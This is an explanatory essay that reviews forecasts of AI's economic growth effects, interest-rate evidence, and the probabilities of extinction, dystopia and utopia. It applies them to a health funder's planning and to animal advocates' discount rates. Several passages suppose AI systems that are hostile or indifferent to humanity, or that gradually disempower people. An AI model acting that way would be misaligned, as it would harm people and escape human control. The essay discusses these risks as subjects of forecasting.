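| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 19.4% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Each person's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 5.0% | 3.3% | 3.1% |
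| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Among economists, disagreement about AI's economic effects contributed about 65 times as much variance as disagreement about the pace of AI progress, but much less than each economist's own uncertainty. A planner who asked only one economist about growth in the 2040s would miss some of the disagreement in the field, though an honest answer would still give a wide range.

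Disagreement about the pace of AI matters little in this survey partly because most economists expect even rapid progress to have modest effects. Suppose the rapid scenario adds 1.4 percentage points to growth, and economists' probabilities for it typically differ from the average by 10 points. Disagreement about pace then contributes (1.4 × 0.1)², or about 0.02, to a total variance of 4.7. If everyone agreed that rapid progress would add 25 points to growth, the same disagreement would contribute (25 × 0.1)², or 6.25, more than the current total.

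The rapid scenario was also broad, so one respondent might have imagined AI barely past the threshold and another AI far beyond it. The calculation would count any resulting difference in their growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues thought this had only a limited effect, because respondents' written explanations suggested they had interpreted the scenarios similarly.

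The pooled results also understate disagreement about the explosive growth that Erdil and Besiroglu considered. When the researchers pooled the forecasts into a single distribution, they capped growth at 10% so that a few very high figures would not dominate the variance. As a result, someone who expected 11% and someone who expected 30% would appear to agree. The cap mattered most for AI experts, a quarter of whom gave a central forecast of 10% or more for 2045–2049 in the rapid scenario. It does not affect the medians in the growth table.

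The survey suggests that a more accurate forecast of when AGI will arrive would leave the clinic funder with most of her uncertainty about the economy. She would also need to know how quickly hospitals, firms and governments will adopt AI, and her own field may have better evidence on that than AI researchers do. The survey covers only the United States, though LEAP has also asked about growth in poorer countries.

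### What different growth rates mean for a budget

Small differences in growth rates have large effects over a long plan. The table shows the effect of a constant rate over 25 years. The 18% rate comes from Korinek's model of an economy after AGI, in which productivity could grow even faster while wages collapsed unless governments redistributed income.

| Yearly growth | Where the figure comes from | Output after 25 years, as a multiple of today's |
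|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | An official projection for 2045–2049 | 1.5 |
| 2.5% | Economists, all possibilities | 1.9 |
| 3.5% | Economists, rapid scenario | 2.4 |
| 4.0% | Superforecasters, rapid scenario | 2.7 |
| 5.3% | AI experts, rapid scenario | 3.6 |
| 18% | Korinek's model | 63 |

A finance ministry could adapt to most of these outcomes by revising its plans every few years. If the economy became 63 times as large, a plan built around today's taxes and public services would be of little use. The survey's median forecasts are all much closer to the outcomes that regular revision could handle, although medians give less information about the small chance of an extreme outcome.

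Government planners mostly assume slower growth than any group in the survey. Karger and colleagues compared nine official and private growth forecasts for 2025–2029. Eight were between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the other, from the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the US president's budget, was 2.8%. For 2045–2049, they found projections of 1.3% and 1.6% from the Congressional Budget Office and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The paper's abstract puts the typical long-run baseline slightly higher, at 1.7%.

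If growth stayed at 2.5% instead of 1.6% for 25 years, the economy would end up about 25% larger. The economists' rapid scenario would add roughly as much again. A budget office that took these economists seriously would therefore have to revise its ordinary forecast as well as add a scenario for rapid AI progress.

Government revenue might not keep up with output. The Forecasting Research Institute calculates that US output in 2050 would be $54.7 trillion in the rapid scenario, 25% more than the $43.7 trillion implied by economists' forecasts over all possibilities. But economists also expected workers to receive only 45% of output in the rapid scenario, compared with 50% otherwise. Total pay would then be only about 13% higher (1.25 × 45/50), and so would revenue from a flat tax on wages, which a government might rely on to pay for health care.

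Fewer people would also be paying it. Economists expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62.6% in January 2025 to 55% by 2050 in the rapid scenario. Part of this decline comes from an ageing population. Karger and colleagues compared the slow and rapid scenarios and attributed a little over half of the decline, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. The Congressional Budget Office expects almost no decline, with the share at about 62% in the late 2040s.

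Growth also affects how easily a government can carry debt. Suppose it owes as much as the country produces in a year and pays 2.5% interest after inflation. With growth of 1.6%, it needs a budget surplus before interest payments of about 0.9% of output to keep the debt from growing faster than the economy. With growth of 3.5%, it could run a deficit before interest payments of about 1%. The advantage would disappear if the interest rate rose as much as growth did, which economic theory gives some reason to expect.

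### What interest rates reveal

The commenter Forumite doubted that AI would soon transform the world, partly because capital markets did not seem to expect it. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish had developed this argument on the same forum in 2023 and later in a paper, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. Halperin is also one of Karger's co-authors. The argument appeals to planners because investors, unlike survey respondents, lose money when they are wrong.

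It concerns real interest rates, which are rates after subtracting inflation. People who expect to be much richer in fifteen years have less reason to save for that time, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save for it at all. If either belief became common, fewer people would want to lend and more would want to borrow, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates. A standard formula gives the approximate result:

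r = ρ + θg + δ

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth of consumption per person and *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction. The number *θ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they become richer. If *ρ* is 1%, *θ* is 1, consumption grows by 1.5% a year and nobody expects extinction, the rate is 2.5%. If everyone expected consumption to grow by 10% a year, the rate would be 11%. If they expected 1.5% growth and a 2% yearly chance of extinction, it would be 4.5%.

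Chow, Halperin and Mazlish compared real rates across countries and found that higher rates had tended to go with faster growth, as the formula implies. Rates on long-term US government bonds have been far below what the formula gives when investors confidently expect a boom. In 2025, thirty-year inflation-protected bonds paid about 2.5%, close to the figure for ordinary growth. On this view, investors did not think AI was at all likely to bring explosive growth or end the human race soon.

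The evidence is weaker against someone who thinks a boom is only possible. With the same values of *ρ* and *θ*, a bond that makes a single payment in fifteen years has a yearly rate of 2.5% if investors expect consumption growth to stay at 1.5%. If they see a 25% chance that growth will jump to 10% halfway through, the rate rises only to about 3.3%. If they instead see a 25% chance of extinction before the payment, it rises to about 4.4%.

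Other causes can easily move rates by that much. The real rate on ten-year US government bonds rose by about 3 percentage points between late 2021 and 2025, a period that included ChatGPT's release. But the Federal Reserve was also fighting inflation and the government was borrowing heavily. AI companies can also push rates up by borrowing to build data centres, which they might do because they expect good profits, even if nobody expects AI to transform the economy. Karger and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that five large technology firms invested about $448 billion in 2025.

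In a 2025 paper, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to isolate the effect of AI by examining US bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields usually fell and stayed lower for weeks. According to the formula, a fall could mean that investors had lowered their growth forecasts or had come to think extreme outcomes less likely. Either would be an odd response to an impressive new model if investors expected AI to transform the world. However, the study covers only a few releases, and other news can affect bonds in the same weeks.

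The formula also treats everyone as sharing in the boom. If most of the gains went to a few owners of AI companies, other savers would have no reason to save less, and many might save more because they feared losing their jobs and wanted capital to live on. Economists in Karger's survey expected workers' share of output to fall if AI progressed rapidly. People who are unsure of their future income also tend to save more, which pushes interest rates down.

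Finally, investors may be wrong, and those who know better may be unable to correct the price. A person who expected a boom could bet that bond prices would fall, but would lose money while other investors disagreed. A person who expected extinction would have to collect the winnings early enough to spend them. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish point out that anyone confident of either outcome could still gain by borrowing now at low rates. But few people can borrow enough to move a market worth tens of trillions of dollars, and a lender may demand repayment before the boom arrives.

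The clinic funder would switch to bed nets if the chance of transformation by 2041 were above one third. Bond yields are evidence that investors in general don't regard an early boom as nearly certain, but the effects of inflation, public debt and fear of unemployment on yields could hide the difference between a 10% chance and a 40% chance.

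## How much probability lies on extinction, dystopia and utopia

To put probabilities on DPiepgrass's range from extinction to utopia, the clinic funder needs forecasters who have estimated each outcome directly. Even a sharp rise in interest rates would not show her whether investors expected a boom or extinction.

### Five worlds

The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak described five possible futures in *Five Worlds of AI* (2023). In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls or AI stays too expensive for most jobs, and it disappoints people as nuclear power did. In Futurama, AI matters as much as the industrial or computer revolution, remains a tool, and benefits humanity on the whole. AI-Dystopia has the same technology, but governments and companies use it to watch people, mass unemployment enriches a tiny elite, and rulers no longer need subordinates who might refuse an order. In Singularia,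 AI systems improve themselves until they resemble an alien civilisation, and they treat humans as benevolent gods would. In Paperclipalypse, AI systems are just as powerful but hostile or indifferent, and humanity dies out.

Civilisation recognisably continues in AI-Fizzle, Futurama and AI-Dystopia. A malaria programme would still have patients, staff and a budget in all three, but which one occurs matters a great deal to its funder. In AI-Fizzle, the clinics would run for their full life. In Futurama, each nurse might treat twice as many people. In AI-Dystopia, patients might lose their incomes while the ministry stopped paying. In Singularia, AI would presumably cure malaria, and in Paperclipalypse there would be nobody to treat.

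Aaronson and Barak allowed that these worlds could mix and that one could turn into another. They also thought some people might see Futurama where others saw AI-Dystopia. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Five Worlds of AI* objected that choosing very different examples makes the categories look more distinct than they are.

The essay assigns no probabilities, but forecasters have since supplied some. In Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), 245 people gave Futurama 29.9%, AI-Dystopia 26.3% and Singularia 18.3% by 2050, which leaves 25.5% for the other two worlds combined. Traders have also bet play money in two Manifold markets, *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* and *Which AI future will we get?*, which both run until 2150. The table gives prices from the second market at two times.

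| World | Manifold, 77 traders | Rival market, 55 traders | Rival market, 69 traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 10% | 0.7% | 6% |
| Futurama | 36% | 38% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 9% | 18% | 9% |
| Singularia | 38% | 34% | 19% |
| Paperclipalypse | 7% | 9% | 30% |
| Total for worlds where civilisation recognisably continues | 55% | 57% | 51% |

The price of extinction more than tripled in the rival market, mostly offset by a fall in the price of Singularia. The combined price of the worlds in which civilisation continues changed much less. Traders apparently disagreed more about whether superhuman AI would be kind than about whether it would exist. But these prices are weak evidence, because with so few traders, one determined person can move a price. The rival market's creator called it as much an opinion poll as a prediction market.

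By Metaculus's figures, the chance of extinction or utopia by 2050 is between 18% and 44%, depending on how much of the missing 25.5% belongs to those two outcomes. The funder's clinics have to repay their cost by 2041, so the chance that matters to her is probably smaller.

### Extinction and the death of a tenth of humanity

The XPT produced more careful estimates of extinction after months of debate. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median domain expert gave it 3%. The organisers counted a fall to fewer than 5,000 people as extinction. The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and the domain experts' median was several times higher.

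Superforecasters therefore thought such a catastrophe was more than five times as likely as extinction. Many of them argued that killing everyone would be much harder than killing billions. About two million people live in the Sahara, and perhaps ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes, so an AI would have to hunt down people who posed no threat to it. Others replied that an engineered pathogen or self-replicating machines might reach everyone. The distinction matters to a health planner because a world that had lost a tenth of its people would still need clinics, possibly more than before.

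Some of the superforecasters' optimism came from doubt that AGI would arrive in time. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that it arrived by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the domain experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before this assumption and six times after it, so most of the disagreement was about what AGI would do.

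LEAP's panel answered a similar question between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years:

| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

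Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before anything killed so many people. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause by 2100 and attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI, compared with about 30% under slow progress.

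Both rows are conditional forecasts. The funder can get a rough unconditional forecast by using the probabilities that AI experts gave in Karger's economic survey, which were 38% for slow progress, 46% for moderate and 16% for rapid. The chance by 2100 is then about 3% if moderate progress is as safe as slow progress, and about 7% if it is as dangerous as rapid progress. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, LEAP's 23% figure is the share of panellists that the average expert thought would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to 2030, though people have quoted it as the probability of rapid progress.

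Even assuming rapid progress, these forecasts hardly affect the choice between clinics and nets. If the risk grew steadily between 2030 and 2050, it would be about 3% by 2041. If such a catastrophe would destroy all the good the clinics do, allowing for that risk would reduce their advantage over the nets from 1.5 times to about 1.46.

### Who answers, and to what question

AI researchers give higher probabilities in surveys that ask a broader question. AI Impacts, a research project, surveyed them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. It asks for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer in 2023 was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A few very high answers can raise the mean well above the median. If nine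 people say 5% and one says 90%, the median is 5% and the mean is 13.5%.

AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The median answer doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, adds that 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it drew names from.

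AI Impacts' question had no deadline and included outcomes in which people survive but lose power, so its 10% cannot be compared directly with the XPT's 3%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also objected that framing the question this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Wording can change the answers of people who have thought little about the subject. When researchers connected with the XPT asked members of the public about extinction, the median answer was 5% under one phrasing and 1 in 15 million under another, which asked for odds and gave different examples of probabilities. Specialists should be harder to sway, but the XPT's background material listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%.

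The choice of respondents matters at least as much. Before a Harvard event on the subject, attendees gave a median between 40% and 60% on nearly the same question to which AI researchers had given 5%. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from organisations that work on AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. The XPT's domain experts also had ties to that community, since 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Those ties could mean that the experts understood the risk better, or that people already worried about AI had chosen to specialise in it.

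In autumn 2026, several current and former employees of AI companies gave much higher estimates, some for much nearer dates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who said about 50% without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

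Irving's estimate comes from a series of video interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit. Palisade acknowledges in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* that the interviewers found people through their own contacts, and that those with something to say were more likely to agree to be interviewed. Specialists outside the companies are just as divided. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a Swedish newspaper's survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Three mathematics professors put the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050 at 60–80%, others thought the evidence for such a catastrophe was very weak, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to give a number.

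If the only threat to the clinics were a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, they would still be the better buy, at 1.35 times as good as the nets. At Williams's 70%, they would be only 0.45 times as good. The funder therefore has to decide how much to trust a few alarmed insiders. Their work gives them information that outsiders lack, but none of them has a published record of accurate forecasts about rare disasters. Karger and colleagues, who organised the XPT, don't claim to have the answer either, and they acknowledge limits on how well even skilled forecasters can anticipate unprecedented events.

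### Catastrophes that leave most plans intact

News outlets reported in June 2026 that experts expected AI catastrophes by 2030. They were describing *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study led by the research group MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. In late 2025 the researchers asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three anonymous rounds. Between rounds the experts could read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. For 18 of the risks, they put the chance of catastrophic results by 2030 above 10% if nothing changed. With practical safeguards, five remained above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks, unemployment and inequality, and the centralisation of power.

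The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) defines "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. LEAP's threshold of a tenth of humanity is more than 800 times a million deaths. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so it passes the million-death threshold every two years.

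LEAP also asked about something closer to this scale, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts thought that if such an event occurred, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031, which implies an overall chance of about 16% by that year (0.62 × 0.25).

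That looks low beside 18 risks of more than 10% each. If those risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If they always occurred together, it would be 10%. LEAP also required a single event, so losses from many small frauds could pass $100 billion without counting. The FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025. The median LEAP expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progressed slowly and $70 billion if it progressed rapidly.

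Institutions can prepare for disasters of this size without settling the dispute about extinction. LEAP's panellists most often expected a major event to begin with errors in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack, so a clinic might keep paper copies of its records and enough fuel for its generator.

### How large a change by 2040, and how good

LEAP's panel has also forecast the size of AI's impact, using a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for comparing technologies. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade", and electricity is at level 8, a "technology of the century". Agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10, the highest. In spring 2026 experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI would be at level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10, leaving 30% for level 7 or below. Superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5% for levels 8,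 9 and 10.

The most likely single level is therefore a change like electrification, which gave clinics refrigerated vaccines and light for births at night without replacing the clinics. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that, among people who had also answered in summer 2025, the experts' mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. This rise is consistent with the earlier evidence that forecasters had underestimated AI progress.

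Silver's scale measures the size of a change and leaves open whether it is good. AI Impacts asks about that separately. Respondents assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) reproduces the wording. In 2019 another team put such a question to machine-learning researchers, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives the median answers:

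| Long-run effect on humanity | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as rapid growth in human flourishing | 20% |
| On balance good | 27% |
| More or less neutral | 16% |
| On balance bad | 10% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 2% |

The medians add up to 75% because each is the middle answer for one outcome, and no single respondent gave all five figures. Of those 75 percentage points, 53 lie between the extremes. Headlines about extinction omit that the median probability for "extremely good" was ten times that for "extremely bad".

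Many optimists and pessimists about AI give some probability to the opposite outcome. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 68% of respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey thought good outcomes were more likely than bad. But 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. In LEAP's spring survey, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years.

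### Dystopia without a takeover

Forecasters have spent far less effort on dystopia, probably because it is harder to define. Tournament organisers can count deaths, but they would have trouble deciding whether most lives had gone badly.

LEAP came closest with a question about dictatorship. The Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index classifies two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. Without assuming any particular pace of AI progress, the median expert expected about the same number in 2040. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert saw a roughly 25% chance of four or more, which would mean that at least two of today's eight large democracies had become authoritarian, and a 5% chance of five or more. Those who expected higher numbers argued that AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

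An authoritarian government need not be a dystopia. Spain and Chile both returned to democracy after long dictatorships, and health programmes already work in many authoritarian countries. AI might change this, because a ruler with automated police and soldiers could be much harder to remove. In AI Impacts' latest survey, about 70% of AI researchers were substantially or extremely concerned about authoritarian regimes using AI to control their populations, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

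People could also lose power without a dictator or a rebellion by machines. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Once AI can do this work more cheaply, competition gives each company and government a reason to replace people, even if they would all prefer that nobody did.

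The losses could reinforce one another. A state that collects most of its taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, and those companies can use their wealth to shape its laws. AI systems that produce most news and entertainment could then influence what people think of the arrangement. Even if no AI ever disobeyed an order, humans might eventually be unable to change course, or even to secure what they need to live.

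One reply is that people can have power without working. Pensioners vote and own shares, and in many countries politicians court them. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, pensioners may be safe partly because the state still depends on their working children. Oil states provide some evidence on both sides. Many governments that live on oil revenue pay little attention to what their citizens want, but Norway, a stable democracy before it found oil, has remained one. This suggests that institutions can survive when citizens lose economic leverage, if the institutions are already strong.

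Another reply is that obedient AI could protect people by warning each person of the danger and bargaining on her behalf. It might also help citizens agree on rules they cannot agree on now. But the same obedience would make a company's AI pursue the company's profits, so the outcome would depend on who had the most capable systems. A slow decline would also give people time to notice and resist, provided they acted before they lost the means to resist.

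None of the surveys above separates this outcome from the rest. AI Impacts combines permanent disempowerment with extinction, and the XPT's questions about deaths leave it out. The economists in Karger's survey thought most adults would still be working or looking for work in 2050 even if AI progressed rapidly, so they evidently did not expect the main cause of disempowerment by then. But partial disempowerment would matter to someone planning clinics long before it became complete. Governments pay for health care partly because they need healthy workers, and this reason would weaken as AI replaced those workers.

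### Utopia as a narrow target

In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argued that a near-best future, one in which humanity achieves most of the value it could, is a narrow target. They did not mean that a pleasant future is unlikely, but they thought that even a world of peace and abundance might fall far short because of a single moral mistake, such as mistreating animals or digital minds, or wasting most of the resources within its reach.

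Part of the argument is about how such mistakes combine. Suppose the value of the future depends on ten things, such as how people treat other minds and how they share resources, and humanity scores 80% on each. If the scores multiply, because failure on one undermines success on the rest, the future has only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of its possible value. If the scores are averaged instead, it has 80%.

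Critics can therefore reject the multiplication. They can also argue that good things have diminishing returns, so a rich and happy civilisation on one planet would have most of the value that matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill answered that a limit on the value of good things need not limit the harm done by bad ones, and that a large civilisation could contain a great deal of suffering even if suffering were rare.

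Trade is a more hopeful possibility. Someone who wants to preserve the Earth's wildernesses and someone who wants to settle distant galaxies could both get nearly everything they want. In a companion essay, *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse thought such bargains offered some hope unless a few people held all the power or could extract concessions through threats.

Most planners need a lower standard than a near-best future. A lasting world without malaria or poverty would be a utopia to the clinics' patients, even if a philosopher could describe a world a thousand times better. The narrow-target argument therefore doesn't reduce the 20% that researchers gave to "extremely good" outcomes or the 18.3% that Metaculus's forecasters gave to Singularia. It does show that these numbers are little evidence of whether such a future would be good for anyone other than humans.

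### What it means for an outcome to dominate

People who say that extreme outcomes dominate the future may mean that those outcomes account for most of the probability, most of the expected value, or most of what a plan can affect. These claims are easy to confuse, but evidence for one can be irrelevant to another.

Suppose extinction has a 3% chance and would destroy 1,000 units of value, including the value of all the future lives that would never be lived. In the other 97% of cases, AI causes unemployment, fraud and other disruption that destroys 10 units. The expected loss is 0.03 × 1,000 = 30 units from extinction and 0.97 × 10 = 9.7 units from disruption. Extinction therefore accounts for about 76% of the expected loss, even though its probability is only 3%.

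The result depends on the 1,000 units of loss assigned to extinction. If the same planner counted only people alive today and set that loss at 100 units, the expected loss from extinction would be 3 units, about 24% of the total. With a 3% chance, extinction accounts for most of the expected loss only if it is more than about 32 times as bad as ordinary disruption (0.97/0.03). That threshold rises to about 262 times at the superforecasters' 0.38% and falls to nine times at a 10% chance. Anyone who cares equally about all future generations will rate extinction as far worse than any of these thresholds, so for that person the dispute between superforecasters and domain experts hardly affects the result.

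By the same kind of calculation, missing out on utopia can matter more than extinction. In another 2025 essay, MacAskill supposed that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and that the future, if we survive, achieves on average 10% of its possible value. Ensuring survival without improving the future would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, which is 36 times as much. He chose the numbers as an illustration, and the 10% relies on the narrow-target argument.

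These sums don't include what a particular plan can change. Suppose a large health programme could reduce the harm from ordinary disruption by 1%. Its expected benefit would be 0.97 × 0.1, or about 0.1 units. To match that by preventing extinction, it would have to lower the probability of extinction by about one in ten thousand, since avoiding extinction saves 990 units. A regulator that decides how companies may train AI systems might manage that, but a malaria programme almost certainly couldn't, whatever the true risk of extinction.

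Aaronson and Barak used similar reasoning when they suggested that one might focus on the other worlds "for methodological reasons alone", however likely Paperclipalypse is. They thought ordinary regulation would be superfluous in Singularia and could at best delay Paperclipalypse by a few years. AI safety researchers would dispute the claim about Paperclipalypse, since their work assumes they can lower the risk. A donor who could fund either those researchers or rural clinics has to compare the two, and her choice may depend heavily on how she values future generations.

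Once she has chosen clinics, however, her remaining choices matter almost entirely in worlds where people still fall ill and nurses still have to be paid. She can prepare for Futurama by training nurses to use diagnostic software, and for AI-Dystopia by making sure the clinics do not depend on a single ministry for their income.

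## Animal advocates: discounting plans that AI may make obsolete

The clinic funder can ignore worlds in which nobody falls ill, because her clinics would do no good there. Some animal advocates go further and propose ignoring almost everything today's campaigns might achieve after AI transforms the world. They have worked out what this would mean for one of their most successful methods, the cage-free pledge, in which a food company promises to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a certain year.

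### A normal era and a transformed one

In July 2025 Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West published a memo on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A Shallow Review of What Transformative AI Means for Animal Welfare*. Anima International, a charity that campaigns for farm animals in Europe, had asked for advice on how advanced AI should change advocates' work. Vaintrob and West spent two or three days on the memo. Both worked mainly on AI and knew less about animal advocacy. They described their conclusions as best guesses, and nobody has tested the memo's advice.

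Vaintrob and West divide the future into two eras. In the "normal(ish)" era, planners can start from today's world and adjust for trends they can already see. This gives way to a transformed era, in which AI has upended almost everything, perhaps including who governs and whether human work has any economic value. They expect the world to have changed in most respects by about 2035, but they see some chance that the world of 2050 will differ from today's no more than the world of 1990 did. They also accept that the change could be gradual, or that farming could change faster or slower than other industries.

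Vaintrob and West's main claim is that most of today's ways of influencing the world will stop working once AI transforms it. Campaigners can enforce a pledge by McDonald's because the company sells eggs and has managers who care about its reputation. After a transformation, there might be no McDonald's, no human managers and no egg farms. Vaintrob and West therefore advise advocates to count a project's benefits up to the transformation and value later ones at about zero, unless they have a specific reason to expect those benefits to last.

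One objection is that the transformed era could contain so many animals that even a tiny chance of helping them would outweigh everything else. Vaintrob and West reply that a project aimed at that era could as easily do harm. Suppose an ordinary campaign does 1 unit of good, and a second project has a 1% chance of affecting the transformed world, where it would do either 1,000 units of good or 1,000 units of harm. If good and harm are equally likely, the second project's expected value is zero. If the odds are 55 to 45 in favour of good, its expected value is 0.01 × (0.55 − 0.45) × 1,000 = 1 unit, the same as the ordinary campaign's. If the odds are reversed, its expected value is −1 unit.

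When so much is at stake, even a weak reason to expect more good than harm can justify a project. Vaintrob and West think advocates usually lack even that, because uncertainty about a project's effects grows very quickly once the world becomes strange. Anyone who disagrees has to explain why they expect a particular project to do more good than harm, even though neither side can describe the world it would affect.

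### How long a pledge matters

Anima International had also paid for an estimate of how much good its Polish campaigns do per dollar. In *Cost-effectiveness of Anima International Poland*, Šimčikas had to estimate how long a cage-free pledge would keep helping hens. He assumed a 1.5% chance each year until 2049, and 2.5% each year for the following century, that something would make the pledge irrelevant, such as human extinction, the collapse of society, cheap meat grown from cells or hens bred not to suffer. He based these figures partly on intuition and partly on a Metaculus forecast that people would slaughter about as many chickens in 2052 as now, but only 12% as many in 2122.

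At those rates, a pledge has a 69% chance of still being relevant after 25 years (0.985²⁵). The chance falls to one half about 12 years later, which gives the median of 37 years that Vaintrob and West quote. Their alternative curve, which gives more weight to AI, has a median of nine years. They thought this curve was better but still too simple, and did not strongly endorse it.

Even a pledge that is still relevant may make no difference. The median guess among the people Šimčikas asked was that the European Union would ban cages around 2055. After such a ban, companies would have to stop caging hens whether or not they had pledged to. He therefore multiplied the chance that a pledge was still relevant by the difference it would make to the share of hens that were cage-free, and estimated 26 years of impact.

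Vaintrob and West also suggest a simpler method, which is to reduce a project's expected value by a flat 10% a year for the chance that it has become obsolete. With a yearly obsolescence discount of *d*, a benefit *t* years away keeps (1 − *d*)ᵗ of its value. At 10%, the value halves every 6.6 years, and a pledge that would otherwise help hens for ever delivers about 65% of its total discounted value in its first ten years (1 − 0.9¹⁰). One commenter on the memo preferred 3%, citing a forecast that AI would need about twenty years to automate all remote work. The table compares these rates with Šimčikas's first one, treating each as permanent.

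| Yearly discount | Time for value to halve | Share of total value earned in the first ten years | Value left if the benefits start eight years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (Šimčikas, until 2049) | 46 years | 14% | 89% |
| 3% (commenter) | 23 years | 26% | 78% |
| 10% (Vaintrob and West) | 6.6 years | 65% | 43% |

The choice of discount rate can change which project looks better. Suppose a new law would help twice as many hens as a quick campaign but would take effect eight years later. At 3% the law is worth about 1.57 times as much as the campaign, and at 10% only 0.86 times as much. By the same calculation, the clinic funder's clinics remain a better buy than bed nets if they have at least a two-thirds chance of still being useful after fifteen years, which requires a rate below about 2.7%.

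Vaintrob and West did not derive their 10% from a forecast, though they suggested that advocates could commission one. LEAP's experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would at least match that of agriculture. If only a change of that size would make a pledge irrelevant, the yearly rate over the fourteen years to 2040 would be about 3%. The AI Futures Project's dates for AGI would give a rate far above 10% if pledges became irrelevant as soon as AGI existed. A flat rate also implies that every year is equally risky, although a pledge that had survived a transformation might be fairly safe afterwards.

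Under Šimčikas's rates, a pledge that would make a full difference for thirty years, until a ban in 2055, has about 24 expected years of benefit. At a 10% discount rate it has 9.6, about 60% less. That reduction could push a campaign below its rivals, but a very cost-effective one would still be well worth funding.

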